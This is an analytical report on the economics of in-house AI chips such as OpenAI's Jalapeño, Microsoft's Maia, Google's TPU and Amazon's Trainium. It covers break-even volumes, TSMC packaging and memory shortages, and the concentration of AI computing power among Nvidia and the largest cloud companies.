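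The largest programmes deploy chips on this scale. According to Shan and colleagues, a Jalapeño system with 128 chips needs roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, and OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts. That would power about 80,000 chips, enough to break even in the example at r = 0.8 but not at 0.5. Meta has committed to more than a gigawatt of its own chips over 12 months. At an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt would power 500,000 chips, but if Meta divided them equally among four designs, each design's development cost would be spread over only 125,000 chips. Reusing parts of one design in the next would lower that cost.

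Including power costs helps the in-house chip only if it does more work per watt than the GPU. Suppose that power, cooling and the building add \$10,000 to the lifetime cost of each GPU. If the in-house chip needs as much power as the GPU, its cost also rises by \$10,000, and the saving per chip at r = 0.8 falls from \$17,000 to \$15,000. The break-even volume then rises to about 67,000, and a chip with r = 0.5 never breaks even. If the in-house chip needs only half the power, the saving at r = 0.8 rises to \$20,000 and the break-even volume falls to 50,000.

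Delay does far more damage, mainly because Nvidia's GPUs improve in the meantime. A programme that runs six months late might spend another \$50 million on engineers, which raises the break-even volume at r = 0.8 only from 59,000 chips to 62,000. But if the work that a dollar of GPU spending buys doubles each year, the GPU spending that each in-house chip replaces falls from \$32,000 to about \$22,600 in those six months, and the break-even volume rises to 131,000. After a year's delay it is a million, and after 13 months the chip can't break even at any volume. The doubling is an assumption, but a modest one compared with the 5.4-fold gain per megawatt that SemiAnalysis calculated between GB200 and Vera Rubin, which are two generations apart.

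The formula leaves out two benefits. When GPUs are scarce, a company may be unable to buy them at any price, so even a mediocre in-house chip adds output. A credible in-house chip may also help its owner negotiate lower GPU prices. A 5 per cent discount on 500,000 GPUs at \$40,000 each would save \$1 billion, as much as the development cost in the example. A programme can therefore be worthwhile even if its chips never break even on their own.

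### Maia 200, Olympus and Dojo

Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026* (June 2025) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that mass production of Microsoft's next Maia chip, code-named Braga, had slipped by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026. The report cited three people involved in the programme, who expected the chip to fall well short of Blackwell. They blamed the delay on unanticipated design changes, a shortage of staff and high turnover.

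Microsoft launched the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026, with better specifications than the forecast suggested. Its four-bit peak roughly equals that of the original Blackwell, and its memory bandwidth is only an eighth lower. No published test compares it with a named Nvidia system, so the sources may still have been right about real workloads. Because of the delay, Nvidia was already selling Blackwell Ultra when Maia 200 launched, which left Maia 200 a third behind the leading GPU on four-bit speed instead of level with it.

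The delay also changed Microsoft's plans for later chips. The company had intended to follow Braga with Braga-R in 2026 and Clea in 2027. TrendForce, again citing The Information, reported that Microsoft decided instead on a chip for 2027 with performance between Braga's and Braga-R's. Microsoft's executives hoped it would still outperform Nvidia's 2027 products by up to 30 per cent.

Meta's Olympus was a more ambitious chip, designed for both training and inference and planned for 2028 or 2029. In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta had cancelled it, after what Tech Brew describes as several development roadblocks. In September, Song gave cost as a main reason. According to 杨, he said that a chip for both jobs that cost about 30 per cent more would be completely unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts.

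Ma and colleagues instead attribute the cancellation to an overly aggressive system and packaging design and to software that was far from ready. Both accounts can be true, since difficult packaging raises costs. But Song led the programme and had reason to present the cancellation as a business decision. The 30 per cent in his remark was also a condition, not a published estimate for Olympus.

Song's reasoning about scale is sound in any case. In the break-even example, a 30 per cent increase in unit cost adds \$4,500 to each chip. A company installing 500,000 chips would pay an extra \$2.25 billion, more than twice the development cost. If most of those chips ran only inference, the company would get little benefit from the circuits and network links that training requires.

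Cancelling a chip two or three years before launch is also much cheaper than installing a bad one. But frequent changes of plan can make suppliers wary. Ma and colleagues report that Meta's suppliers have lost faith after it cancelled designs they had been chosen to work on, and that some would rather work on Amazon's or Google's chips. Meta has since started another chip based on Rivos' technology, called Phoebe, with tape-out scheduled for 2028, but some of its staff doubt that Meta will finish this one either.

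Tesla built its Dojo supercomputer around its own chips to train its driving software on video recorded by its cars. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Disbands Dojo Supercomputer Team, Unwinding Key AI Effort* (August 2025) reported that chief executive Elon Musk had ordered the project shut down and that its leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving. About 20 team members had recently left for a start-up, DensityAI. Musk said it made no sense for Tesla to split its resources between two quite different chip designs. Reuters quoted him as saying that Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips would be excellent for inference and "at least pretty good for training".

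This argument was about volume, since Tesla can install an inference chip in every car and robot it makes, whereas a training chip goes only into its own data centres. But the consolidation did not last. In November 2026, ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), a Russian report on Tesla's plans, listed a separate training chip, Dojo 3, beside two generations of inference chips. Musk said that month that AI5 would go first into Tesla's Optimus robots and its training clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*. The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reports that Tesla has also scrapped AI4.5, which was to be the next chip for its cars. Because Tesla changes its plans this often, the listing of Dojo 3 is weak evidence that Tesla will build it.

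### The risk of a fixed fleet

A company can use its GPUs to train a model one week and serve users the next by changing the software, but it can't move inference chips such as Jalapeño to training. If demand shifts, some of its chips may stand idle while it runs short of others. It can easily rent out spare GPUs because most outside developers already have software for them, but it would find fewer customers for spare in-house chips.

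The same problem arises within inference if a company buys one kind of chip for reading prompts and another for writing replies. Suppose a site has 60 prompt chips and 40 reply chips, and the traffic changes until each request needs equal time on both. The 40 reply chips can keep only 40 prompt chips busy, so 20 prompt chips sit idle. With 100 general-purpose chips, the company could assign 50 to each task and serve 25 per cent more requests. The specialised chips would have to be 25 per cent faster to match them. In the break-even example, 20 per cent idle time lowers r from 0.8 to 0.64 and raises the break-even volume from 59,000 to about 94,000.

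Shan and colleagues give this as the reason OpenAI built one chip for both stages. The proportions of new input, stored context and output have changed considerably as chatbots gave way to reasoning models and then to agents, and they also vary during the day. Splitting the stages can still be worthwhile where demand is large, stable and predictable. GPU operators often split the stages too, but their chips are all the same, so software can move chips from one stage to the other.

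Buying from Nvidia still carries the risk if the buyer orders a special version. Meta ordered its GB200 systems with one GPU for each central processor instead of the usual two, because that suited the models that recommend posts and advertisements. Ma and colleagues calculate that this raised the total cost of ownership by 14 per cent, mostly for processors and memory that Meta's language-model teams did not use. They report that all of Meta's GB200 systems had this design and that the decision cost the company billions of dollars.

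Designers can also build some flexibility into a specialised chip. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes a Meta chip that is used to train recommendation models and has 12 network connections in its package. If its models change, Meta can reassign these connections between traffic within a rack and traffic to other racks without replacing hardware, but the balance between arithmetic and memory stays fixed.

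The risk of idle chips also depends on how many a company buys. If inference never falls below 60 per cent of its computing, it can run that 60 per cent on inference chips and use GPUs for the rest. The inference chips then stay busy, and the GPUs handle the work that varies. Most hyperscalers can do this because they still buy GPUs in large numbers. It protects them against swings in demand, but not against a new kind of model that runs badly on the inference chips.

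### Demand and experience at Google and Amazon

Google began using its first TPU in 2015, for inference only, and added training with the second generation in 2017. The seventh, Ironwood, arrived in late 2025. Google has therefore sustained a pace of about one generation every 20 months for a decade, though Nvidia's current pace is faster. Google's search, advertising and language models provided plenty of demand for each generation before it needed outside customers. A long series also lowers the cost of each new chip, because engineers can reuse much of the compiler, network and chip design. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis was calling the TPU the world's best inference system and believed that Google was serving most of Anthropic's fast-growing inference demand.

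Amazon had less demand of its own, so it relied on Anthropic's. In November 2024 it invested another \$4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as its main training partner. By September 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, Amazon was building three campuses for Anthropic with more than 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, and the largest would hold just under a million Trainium2 chips.

Trainium2 was far weaker than the leading GPU, the GB200, which has 2.75 times its memory bandwidth and almost four times its sixteen-bit speed. That gives an r of about 0.36 for work limited by memory and 0.27 for work limited by arithmetic. At either value, the chip would never break even in the example above, where each chip costs \$15,000. Trainium2 could still break even because it was much cheaper. At a hypothetical unit cost of \$5,000 and an r of 0.36, the break-even volume is about 106,000 chips,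 roughly a tenth of what Amazon planned for one campus.

Anthropic was heavily involved in designing Trainium, which also reduced the guesswork, because a developer that knows what it plans to train can specify hardware for models that do not exist yet. SemiAnalysis compared the arrangement to Anthropic using Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, as a contractor for its own custom chip. Amazon took on a different risk, since a programme with one dominant customer suffers badly if that customer leaves, and Anthropic has kept buying TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

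Even with a large customer, an in-house programme needs a usable chip ready in time. Amazon had one when its customer needed it. Microsoft's large customer was OpenAI, whose entire cloud spending of more than \$10 billion went through Microsoft in mid-2025, according to SemiAnalysis. But Maia 100 was designed for other work and its successor was late, so Microsoft served that demand mainly with GPUs.

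### Can others repeat Jalapeño's nine months?

OpenAI believes Jalapeño's development was the fastest ever for an advanced high-performance custom chip. It credits Broadcom's expertise, close work between its own hardware and software teams, and its AI models, which sped up parts of the design. All About Circuits reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC the time the models saved "was very surprising to us". OpenAI has not said how long the work would have taken without the models.

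The clearest evidence of the models' contribution is the reduction in circuit size. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance made the matrix units 10 per cent smaller and the units for other parallel arithmetic 8 per cent smaller, with better speed and power use than the first versions. Smaller units leave room for more of them on the die. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had also improved the designs of small general-purpose processor cores, and described similar work on AMD's hardware.

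Part of the speed came from Broadcom. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, which shortens the schedule with or without AI. Other companies can hire Broadcom too, as Meta already does. Shan and colleagues also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and an unusually strong team. Those are harder to copy, particularly for a programme like Microsoft's in 2025, which was losing staff and changing its design midway.

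OpenAI's next chip will be a better test. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported in August that a second generation was deep in development and a third was taking shape. The team now has working software, measurements from real chips, a simulator accurate to within 5 per cent and stronger AI models. But Shan and colleagues suggest that starting from nothing helped OpenAI with its first chip, because it didn't have to stay compatible with older software. For the second, OpenAI will have to either support the software it wrote for the first or rewrite it.

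Faster design would not shorten the whole schedule by much. Jalapeño's design took nine months. If it had taken the usual 18 to 24, the programme would have reached volume production after 50 to 56 months instead of 41, so the faster design cut the schedule by about a fifth to a quarter. The factory took about six months to deliver the first chips, and OpenAI expects most of the production to come two years after tape-out. AI can help engineers find faults sooner and write kernels faster, but it doesn't give them more manufacturing capacity.

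AI-assisted design will not necessarily help in-house programmes catch up, because Nvidia and AMD can use the same tools. It would help in-house programmes most by lowering the development cost, F, because the break-even volume falls in proportion. At r = 0.8, halving F to \$500 million would cut that volume from 59,000 chips to about 29,000, within reach of companies much smaller than Google or Amazon.

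## Does designing its own chip free a company from its suppliers?

A company that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's price, but it still needs the factories and memory makers that supply Nvidia. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all rely on TSMC to make their processors, and their chips need the same kind of memory as Nvidia's. TSMC's capacity and this memory were both scarce in late 2026, so designing a chip mostly changes a company's priority among the buyers competing for the same supply.

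### Jalapeño's supply chain

OpenAI designed Jalapeño's architecture, and Broadcom turned it into a layout that a factory could manufacture. OpenAI also credits Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, with the boards, racks and complete systems. Its announcement doesn't mention the foundry or the memory makers, but the chip depends on them just as much.

| Step | Supplier of Jalapeño, or main suppliers in the market | Does Nvidia rely on the same source? |
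|---|---|---|
| Chip layout | Broadcom | No, Nvidia does this itself |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Yes |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few packaging specialists | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Yes |
| Network switches | Broadcom | No, but TSMC makes both companies' switch chips |
| Server assembly | Celestica | No, Nvidia works with Foxconn and others |

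TSMC, which makes the processor, has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. TSMC also dominates the next step, packaging, with a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). This method places the processor and its memory side by side on a piece of silicon with very fine wiring, then mounts both on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects them to the server. Epoch AI also notes that only three companies make the memory.

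These steps follow a fixed order. Epoch AI assumes that the factory makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before shipping. The memory has to arrive in time for packaging. A company with 100,000 processors but memory for only 60,000 can ship only 60,000 chips.

By choosing Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches, OpenAI avoids Nvidia's networking products. But Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, list Tomahawk 6 and Nvidia's newest switches among the products that use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, as do Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. ("3-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation and doesn't measure any part of the chip.)

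OpenAI now also depends on Broadcom. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) reports that Broadcom helped Google develop the TPU, and that in April Google extended the partnership to 2031. Meta is also a customer. *OpenAI and Broadcom's AI chip has a name* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, praised Jalapeño as the equal of Blackwell and of the TPUs made for Google, another Broadcom customer. A delay or price rise at Broadcom would affect all of these customers' chip programmes.

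### The other programmes

The table lists the main suppliers for the other in-house chips, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin for comparison. All of these chips also need high-bandwidth memory from the same three makers.

| Chip | Who designs it | Who makes the processor | Packaging and assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia | TSMC, 3 nm | TSMC's CoWoS, with Amkor and SPIL adding capacity; Foxconn |
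| TPU | Google, with Broadcom and, for some versions, MediaTek | TSMC, 3 nm from TPUv7 | Partly Intel |
| Trainium | Amazon's Annapurna Labs, with outside design firms | TSMC, 3 nm for Trainium3 | Partly Intel |
| Maia 300 | Microsoft | TSMC, 2 nm and 3 nm | |
| MTIA | Meta, with Broadcom | TSMC, 3 nm | |

The companies differ most in who helps with design. Amazon and Microsoft have large in-house chip teams, and Meta's purchase of Rivos should let it rely less on Broadcom. They have far less choice of foundry. Packaging is more flexible. Chiam and colleagues report that Google and Amazon have begun to use EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS.

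Samsung is the other possible foundry. It has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though Tesla also uses TSMC for both. Samsung has also joined Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, so a company that moves production of its in-house chips there may again be behind Nvidia in the queue.

### A shortage that moved

In 2025, packaging and memory limited how many AI chips the industry could make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, measured by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor output. Most of the remaining processor output went into phones and computers, so there was room for AI chips to take a larger share.

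That room shrank quickly when nearly all the main accelerators moved to the 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues forecast in March 2026 that AI products would take just under 60 per cent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because they cover a single process and include networking chips and server processors, but they show why processor manufacture became a bottleneck. TSMC has to construct new buildings before it can install more machines, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for the next two years.

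They also expected the packaging shortage to ease, but it had not by autumn. In July, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September TSMC was still short of capacity for packaging and for both its newest processes.

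When wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) are scarce, an in-house chip adds to the world's supply of computing power only if it gets more work out of each wafer. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for phones in 2026 to AI chips, it could make about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7 chips, which is about 6 GPUs or 14 TPUs per wafer. A Rubin GPU therefore makes better use of a wafer if it does more than about twice as much work as a TPUv7. Nvidia's figures for Vera Rubin imply a much larger difference, so moving wafers from Rubin to TPUv7 would probably reduce total output, even if it saved Google money.

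### Who gets the capacity

A new factory or packaging line costs billions of dollars before it produces anything, so suppliers favour customers who promise to buy for years or pay in advance. Nvidia does both. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows that the company's supply and capacity commitments rose from \$119 billion in April 2026 to \$279 billion in July, mainly to secure memory. *Nvidia's revenue hits \$115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates \$20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they had reached \$390 billion by November.

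The \$390 billion would cover more than three years of Nvidia's production costs at the rate of the quarter to October. Nvidia reported revenue of \$115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for that quarter, so it spent about \$29 billion on making what it sold. But Nvidia plans to grow quickly. *Nvidia's \$390 Billion Memory Stockpile* (Scott, 2026) puts about \$203 billion of the total in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, or roughly \$51 billion a quarter.

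Some of Nvidia's agreements reserve production lines before they exist. Nvidia (2026) describes these:

- Amkor, a packaging company, is expanding in Arizona and South Korea under agreements worth nearly \$3 billion, which include prepayments.
- SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, will use multibillion-dollar funding from Nvidia to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by mid-2029.
- Kinsus, which makes substrates, plans to expand its Nvidia-only capacity by more than 3.5 times by the third quarter of 2028.

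October's agreements also covered chip testing and optical parts. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, concludes that Nvidia has reserved capacity at nearly every stage of production. Nvidia's money creates new capacity, but competitors can't use the production lines that suppliers have dedicated to Nvidia.

Nvidia also has the largest share of existing packaging capacity. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half the total. Broadcom and AMD have the next-largest shares. Broadcom has to divide its share among several customers, so Google, OpenAI and Meta may compete with each other for packaging as well as with Nvidia.

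Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging may fall in 2027. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that the bank Morgan Stanley expects AMD to gain share because AI agents increase demand for its processors. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* estimates that AMD will get 130,000 wafers, or 9 per cent of the total, in 2026 and 530,000, or 20 per cent, in 2027. This implies that the total will grow from about 1.4 million wafers to 2.65 million. If Nvidia's share fell from 53 to 40 per cent, it would get over a third more wafers than in 2026.

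Demand on that scale may exceed what TSMC can package. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month, or 2.4 million a year if TSMC kept up that pace. Packaging specialists could cover some of the shortfall, but Nvidia has reserved part of their new capacity too.

Large in-house programmes can still win manufacturing capacity. Chiam and colleagues, who call TSMC a "kingmaker", say it favours AI customers over phone makers because AI chips are larger, sell for more and come with multi-year orders. Like Nvidia, Google and Amazon offer these advantages. DigiTimes reports that Amazon's chip unit gained 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 after it sent more designs to TSMC. A smaller programme, such as Meta's, has less to offer TSMC.

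### How many Maia chips?

Microsoft's plans for its Maia 300 chip show how much depends on TSMC's allocation. In August 2026, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* that Microsoft was seeking capacity for more than 300,000 of the chips in 2027. Two months later, Kitson (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Maia 300 chip to reduce dependence on Nvidia* that the company planned to install more than a million by the next year. In its announcement, covered in The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026), Microsoft gave no number of chips, only several gigawatts of Maia capacity, with large-scale deployment starting in 2027.

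At about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, 300,000 chips would draw about 0.5 gigawatts and a million would draw 1.7 gigawatts. Three gigawatts would take about 1.7 million chips, so the larger reported figure fits Microsoft's announcement better. The two reports may not conflict, since Microsoft could have raised its order after August, or the larger plan could run beyond 2027.

Neither number shows what TSMC has agreed to make. The chip needs both the 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, and capacity for both was short in September. Microsoft can afford large commitments, as it plans more than €157 billion of capital spending in 2026, but that also has to pay for buildings and Nvidia's GPUs. Until there is evidence of a larger allocation, 300,000 is the safer estimate for 2027.

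### The memory shortage

Memory is harder to obtain because AI companies compete for it with makers of phones, computers and ordinary servers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as standard memory, and that HBM4, the newest generation, takes nearly four times as much. Each new accelerator also tends to need more high-bandwidth memory. Amazon's Trainium2 uses stacks of 8 memory chips and its Trainium3 uses stacks of 12, which hold 50 per cent more memory if each chip has the same capacity.

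Memory makers used to earn more from high-bandwidth memory than from standard memory, so they had reason to switch production to it. In 2026 the price of standard memory rose so much that this advantage disappeared. Chiam and colleagues expected buyers to pay more in contracts for 2027. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed that prices had risen more than the company expected and were "headed even higher into next year", Manufacturing Dive reports. She expected Nvidia's own supply to fall short of demand until at least early 2028.

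Higher memory prices can help an in-house programme if Nvidia raises its prices in response. In the earlier break-even example, development costs \$1 billion and the in-house chip does 80 per cent as much work as a GPU. Suppose each chip contains \$4,000 of memory and the price of memory doubles.

| Nvidia's response | GPU price | In-house unit cost | Saving per in-house chip | Break-even volume |
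|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | \$40,000 | \$15,000 | \$17,000 | about 59,000 |
| Absorbs the extra cost | \$40,000 | \$19,000 | \$13,000 | about 77,000 |
| Adds \$4,000 to the price | \$44,000 | \$19,000 | \$16,200 | about 62,000 |
| Keeps its 75 per cent margin | \$56,000 | \$19,000 | \$25,800 | about 39,000 |

The last case is so favourable because Nvidia would have to raise its price by \$16,000 to keep its margin if its costs rose by \$4,000. Nvidia's actual margin hardly changed between July and October 2026, and Shilov reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the following fiscal year, so it probably won't absorb the whole increase.

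This benefit is worth little to a company that can't get the memory. OpenAI's Jalapeño carries 216 gigabytes of HBM4, three-quarters as much as a Rubin GPU. Nvidia has long relationships with all three memory manufacturers and has committed far more money than any single in-house programme is likely to need. A company starting a new programme must either sign contracts early, before it knows how well its chip works, or pay whatever the remaining supply costs.

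### Companies that still need Nvidia

Some in-house chips may use Nvidia's technology. In December 2025, Amazon announced that it was designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, a programme through which Nvidia offers its fast links for other companies' chips. Amazon could then put Trainium4 and Nvidia's GPUs in racks of a common design. It would also get a proven switched network, whereas the first version of Amazon's own switched network, for Trainium3, was a compromise.

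If Amazon used NVLink to connect its Trainium4 chips, it would depend on Nvidia for the part of the system that lets many chips work as one. Nvidia could earn money from a competing chip and would have some influence over its price and schedule. But Amazon doesn't have to use NVLink in every Trainium4 system just because the chip supports it, and it will negotiate from a stronger position if it keeps developing its own network.

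OpenAI's reliance is larger and will last longer. In August 2026, the month of Jalapeño's first benchmark results, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to \$105 billion of obligations for a 4.25-gigawatt (approximate) campus in Ohio. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years, and with limited exceptions it will hold only Nvidia's systems. Nvidia expects each generation installed there to include about 1.5 million GPUs. OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts. Few chip suppliers could guarantee that much for a customer, so Nvidia's financial strength helps it keep customers that have a good chip of their own.

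The hyperscalers are also buying more from Nvidia. Its sales to them doubled from \$24.2 billion in the quarter ending July 2025 to \$48.7 billion a year later, while Google and Amazon greatly expanded their own chip programmes. The hyperscalers might have bought even more GPUs without their own chips, but those chips have so far met part of the growth in demand without reducing Nvidia's sales.

### What an in-house chip changes

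The clearest gain for a company that designs its own chips is that it no longer pays Nvidia's margin on them. It still pays the margins of TSMC, the memory makers and any design partner, and those suppliers can also raise their prices during a shortage.

Having a good chip of its own helps a company less in bargaining with Nvidia when GPUs are scarce. The company can threaten to order fewer GPUs, but Nvidia expects demand to exceed supply until at least early 2028, so another customer would probably buy them. An in-house programme also makes the company a customer of the suppliers whose capacity is scarce, either directly or through Broadcom, which gives it a second way to get computing power when Nvidia has sold out.

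Designing its own chips gives a company some choice about which shortages it faces. Microsoft can make the demanding parts of Maia 300 on the 2-nanometre process and the rest on the 3-nanometre one, while Google and Amazon can package some chips at Intel. But none of them can yet replace large numbers of the processors TSMC makes. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan, processors already in production might keep deliveries going for about 16 weeks. After that, most new supply of both Nvidia's GPUs and all five companies' in-house chips would stop.

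## Who gains control of computing power when a few suppliers dominate?

Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power, and five American companies own most of that power. While chips are scarce, Nvidia decides who can buy them, and the five companies decide who can rent them. Nvidia loses some control when another company develops a successful in-house chip, but so far that control has mostly gone to companies that already owned a great deal of computing power.

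### Designers, owners and users

Measuring anyone's share of computing power requires a common unit for very different chips. Epoch AI uses the H100 equivalent. It divides a chip's peak eight-bit speed on dense matrices by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s. If a chip can't do eight-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its sixteen-bit speed instead. The world total was 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*) and about 20 million by May (You, 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*).

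The table shows the latest figures for each level. The last column gives the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration equal to the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Level | Share of AI computing power | Lowest possible index |
|---|---|---|
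| Chip designers | Nvidia, over 60% | 3,600 |
| Owners of installed chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | about 1,000 |
| AI developers who use the chips | Leading developers, less than half together | no reliable figure |

The designer figure comes from *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, which also reports that Google and Amazon designed most of the rest. The ownership figure is for the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the same five companies owned 63 per cent in early 2024. Their concentration index would be about 1,000 if they owned equal amounts, but it is higher because they don't. Ownership is probably still much less concentrated than design, but it is becoming more concentrated.

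Data on who uses the chips are the weakest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, but most leading developers use chips they do not own. You calls the estimates of developers' computing power tentative. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that five or six leading AI labs accounted for about a third of the company's computing power, according to Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋：英伟达客户远不止两家AI巨头，传统业务年增30%–40%*, a Chinese financial news report. Huang had reason to choose a low figure, since he was answering a question about reliance on a few customers, but it is consistent with You's view that most AI computing power is still used for something other than leading developers' work.

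The H100 equivalent probably understates the share of in-house chips. It counts an Nvidia GB300 GPU as about 2.5 H100s and an Amazon Trainium3 chip as about 1.3, yet the two produced roughly equal numbers of tokens per hour in the AgentX test. Doubling the weight of every chip from Nvidia's competitors would reduce Nvidia's share from 60 to 43 per cent. But doubling would be too much for chips with poor software, which do less useful work than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's few in-house chips, and its ownership estimates do not explicitly model chips smuggled into China.

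### Large buyers and a dominant seller

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia earned \$107.6 billion of its \$115.8 billion revenue, or 93 per cent, from data centres. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports \$60.1 billion in sales to hyperscalers, or 56 per cent of the data-centre total. The growth rates it lists imply that the share was about 69 per cent a year earlier. Nvidia is therefore becoming less dependent on hyperscalers as direct buyers, although they also rent some of the GPUs it sells to smaller clouds.

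A widely reported figure makes Nvidia's sales look more concentrated. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* describes Nvidia as reliant on a handful of buyers, some of which may cut back. According to 龙's *三家客户贡献44%营收，英伟达越来越依赖大客户了* (September 2026, in Chinese), The Information found that three customers supplied 44 per cent of revenue, whereas no customer had reached 10 per cent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023.

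Nvidia (2026) confirms the 44 per cent in its filing for the quarter to July, made up of three customers at 16, 15 and 13 per cent. But that figure covers the first half of the fiscal year and does not apply to the \$115.8 billion quarter. Only one customer reached 10 per cent in the July quarter alone. The same three customers supplied at most about 36 per cent of that quarter's revenue, and must have supplied roughly half or more of the previous quarter's.

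These are also direct customers, meaning the companies that pay Nvidia, and they may be server makers that pass the chips on. Dell and Hon Hai, the parent of Foxconn, have been named as possibilities. Between the April and July quarters, Nvidia's sales to direct customers based in Taiwan rose from \$12 billion to \$27 billion, while sales to those based in the United States fell from \$64 billion to \$60 billion. Some large American buyers may have started ordering through Taiwanese manufacturers. The 44 per cent therefore shows that a few companies handle much of Nvidia's output, but not that they use it.

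The final buyers are few as well. Nvidia says some of its indirect customers each account for 10 per cent or more of its revenue. It also says one "AI research and deployment company", a description OpenAI uses for itself, contributes a meaningful amount of revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers.

When a market has few buyers and one dominant seller, each side can hurt the other, and which can do more damage depends on how scarce supply is. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 racks and buyers want 120, including 15 for one buyer. If that buyer leaves, the others still want 105, and Nvidia sells everything it makes. If total demand were only 100, losing that buyer would leave 15 racks unsold. Fifteen per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter is about \$17 billion, of which about \$13 billion is gross profit at the company's margin.

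Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers make losing a large buyer more costly. Shilov reports that they totaled \$540 billion in November, including the \$390 billion for supply and capacity. If demand fell, Nvidia could cancel or reschedule some of its orders but would still have to pay for others.

Large buyers have already obtained better payment terms from Nvidia, even in a shortage. The company now gives some customers with strong credit between 90 days and a year to pay. In July customers owed it \$63 billion, up from \$38 billion in January, and five of them owed 70 per cent of the total. Smaller buyers probably cannot get such terms.

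### How a dominant supplier shapes access

In an ordinary shortage, prices rise until some buyers drop out. Nvidia says its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in its costs, so in a shortage it must also choose who gets chips first. Secwatch.observer reports that by November, Vera Rubin systems were shipping at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and Nebius, which are both newer clouds. Amazon, which has one of the strongest in-house chips, is not on the list. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because Amazon may have ordered later or had its buildings ready later. But a cloud that gets a new generation several months late has a worse product to rent out in the meantime.

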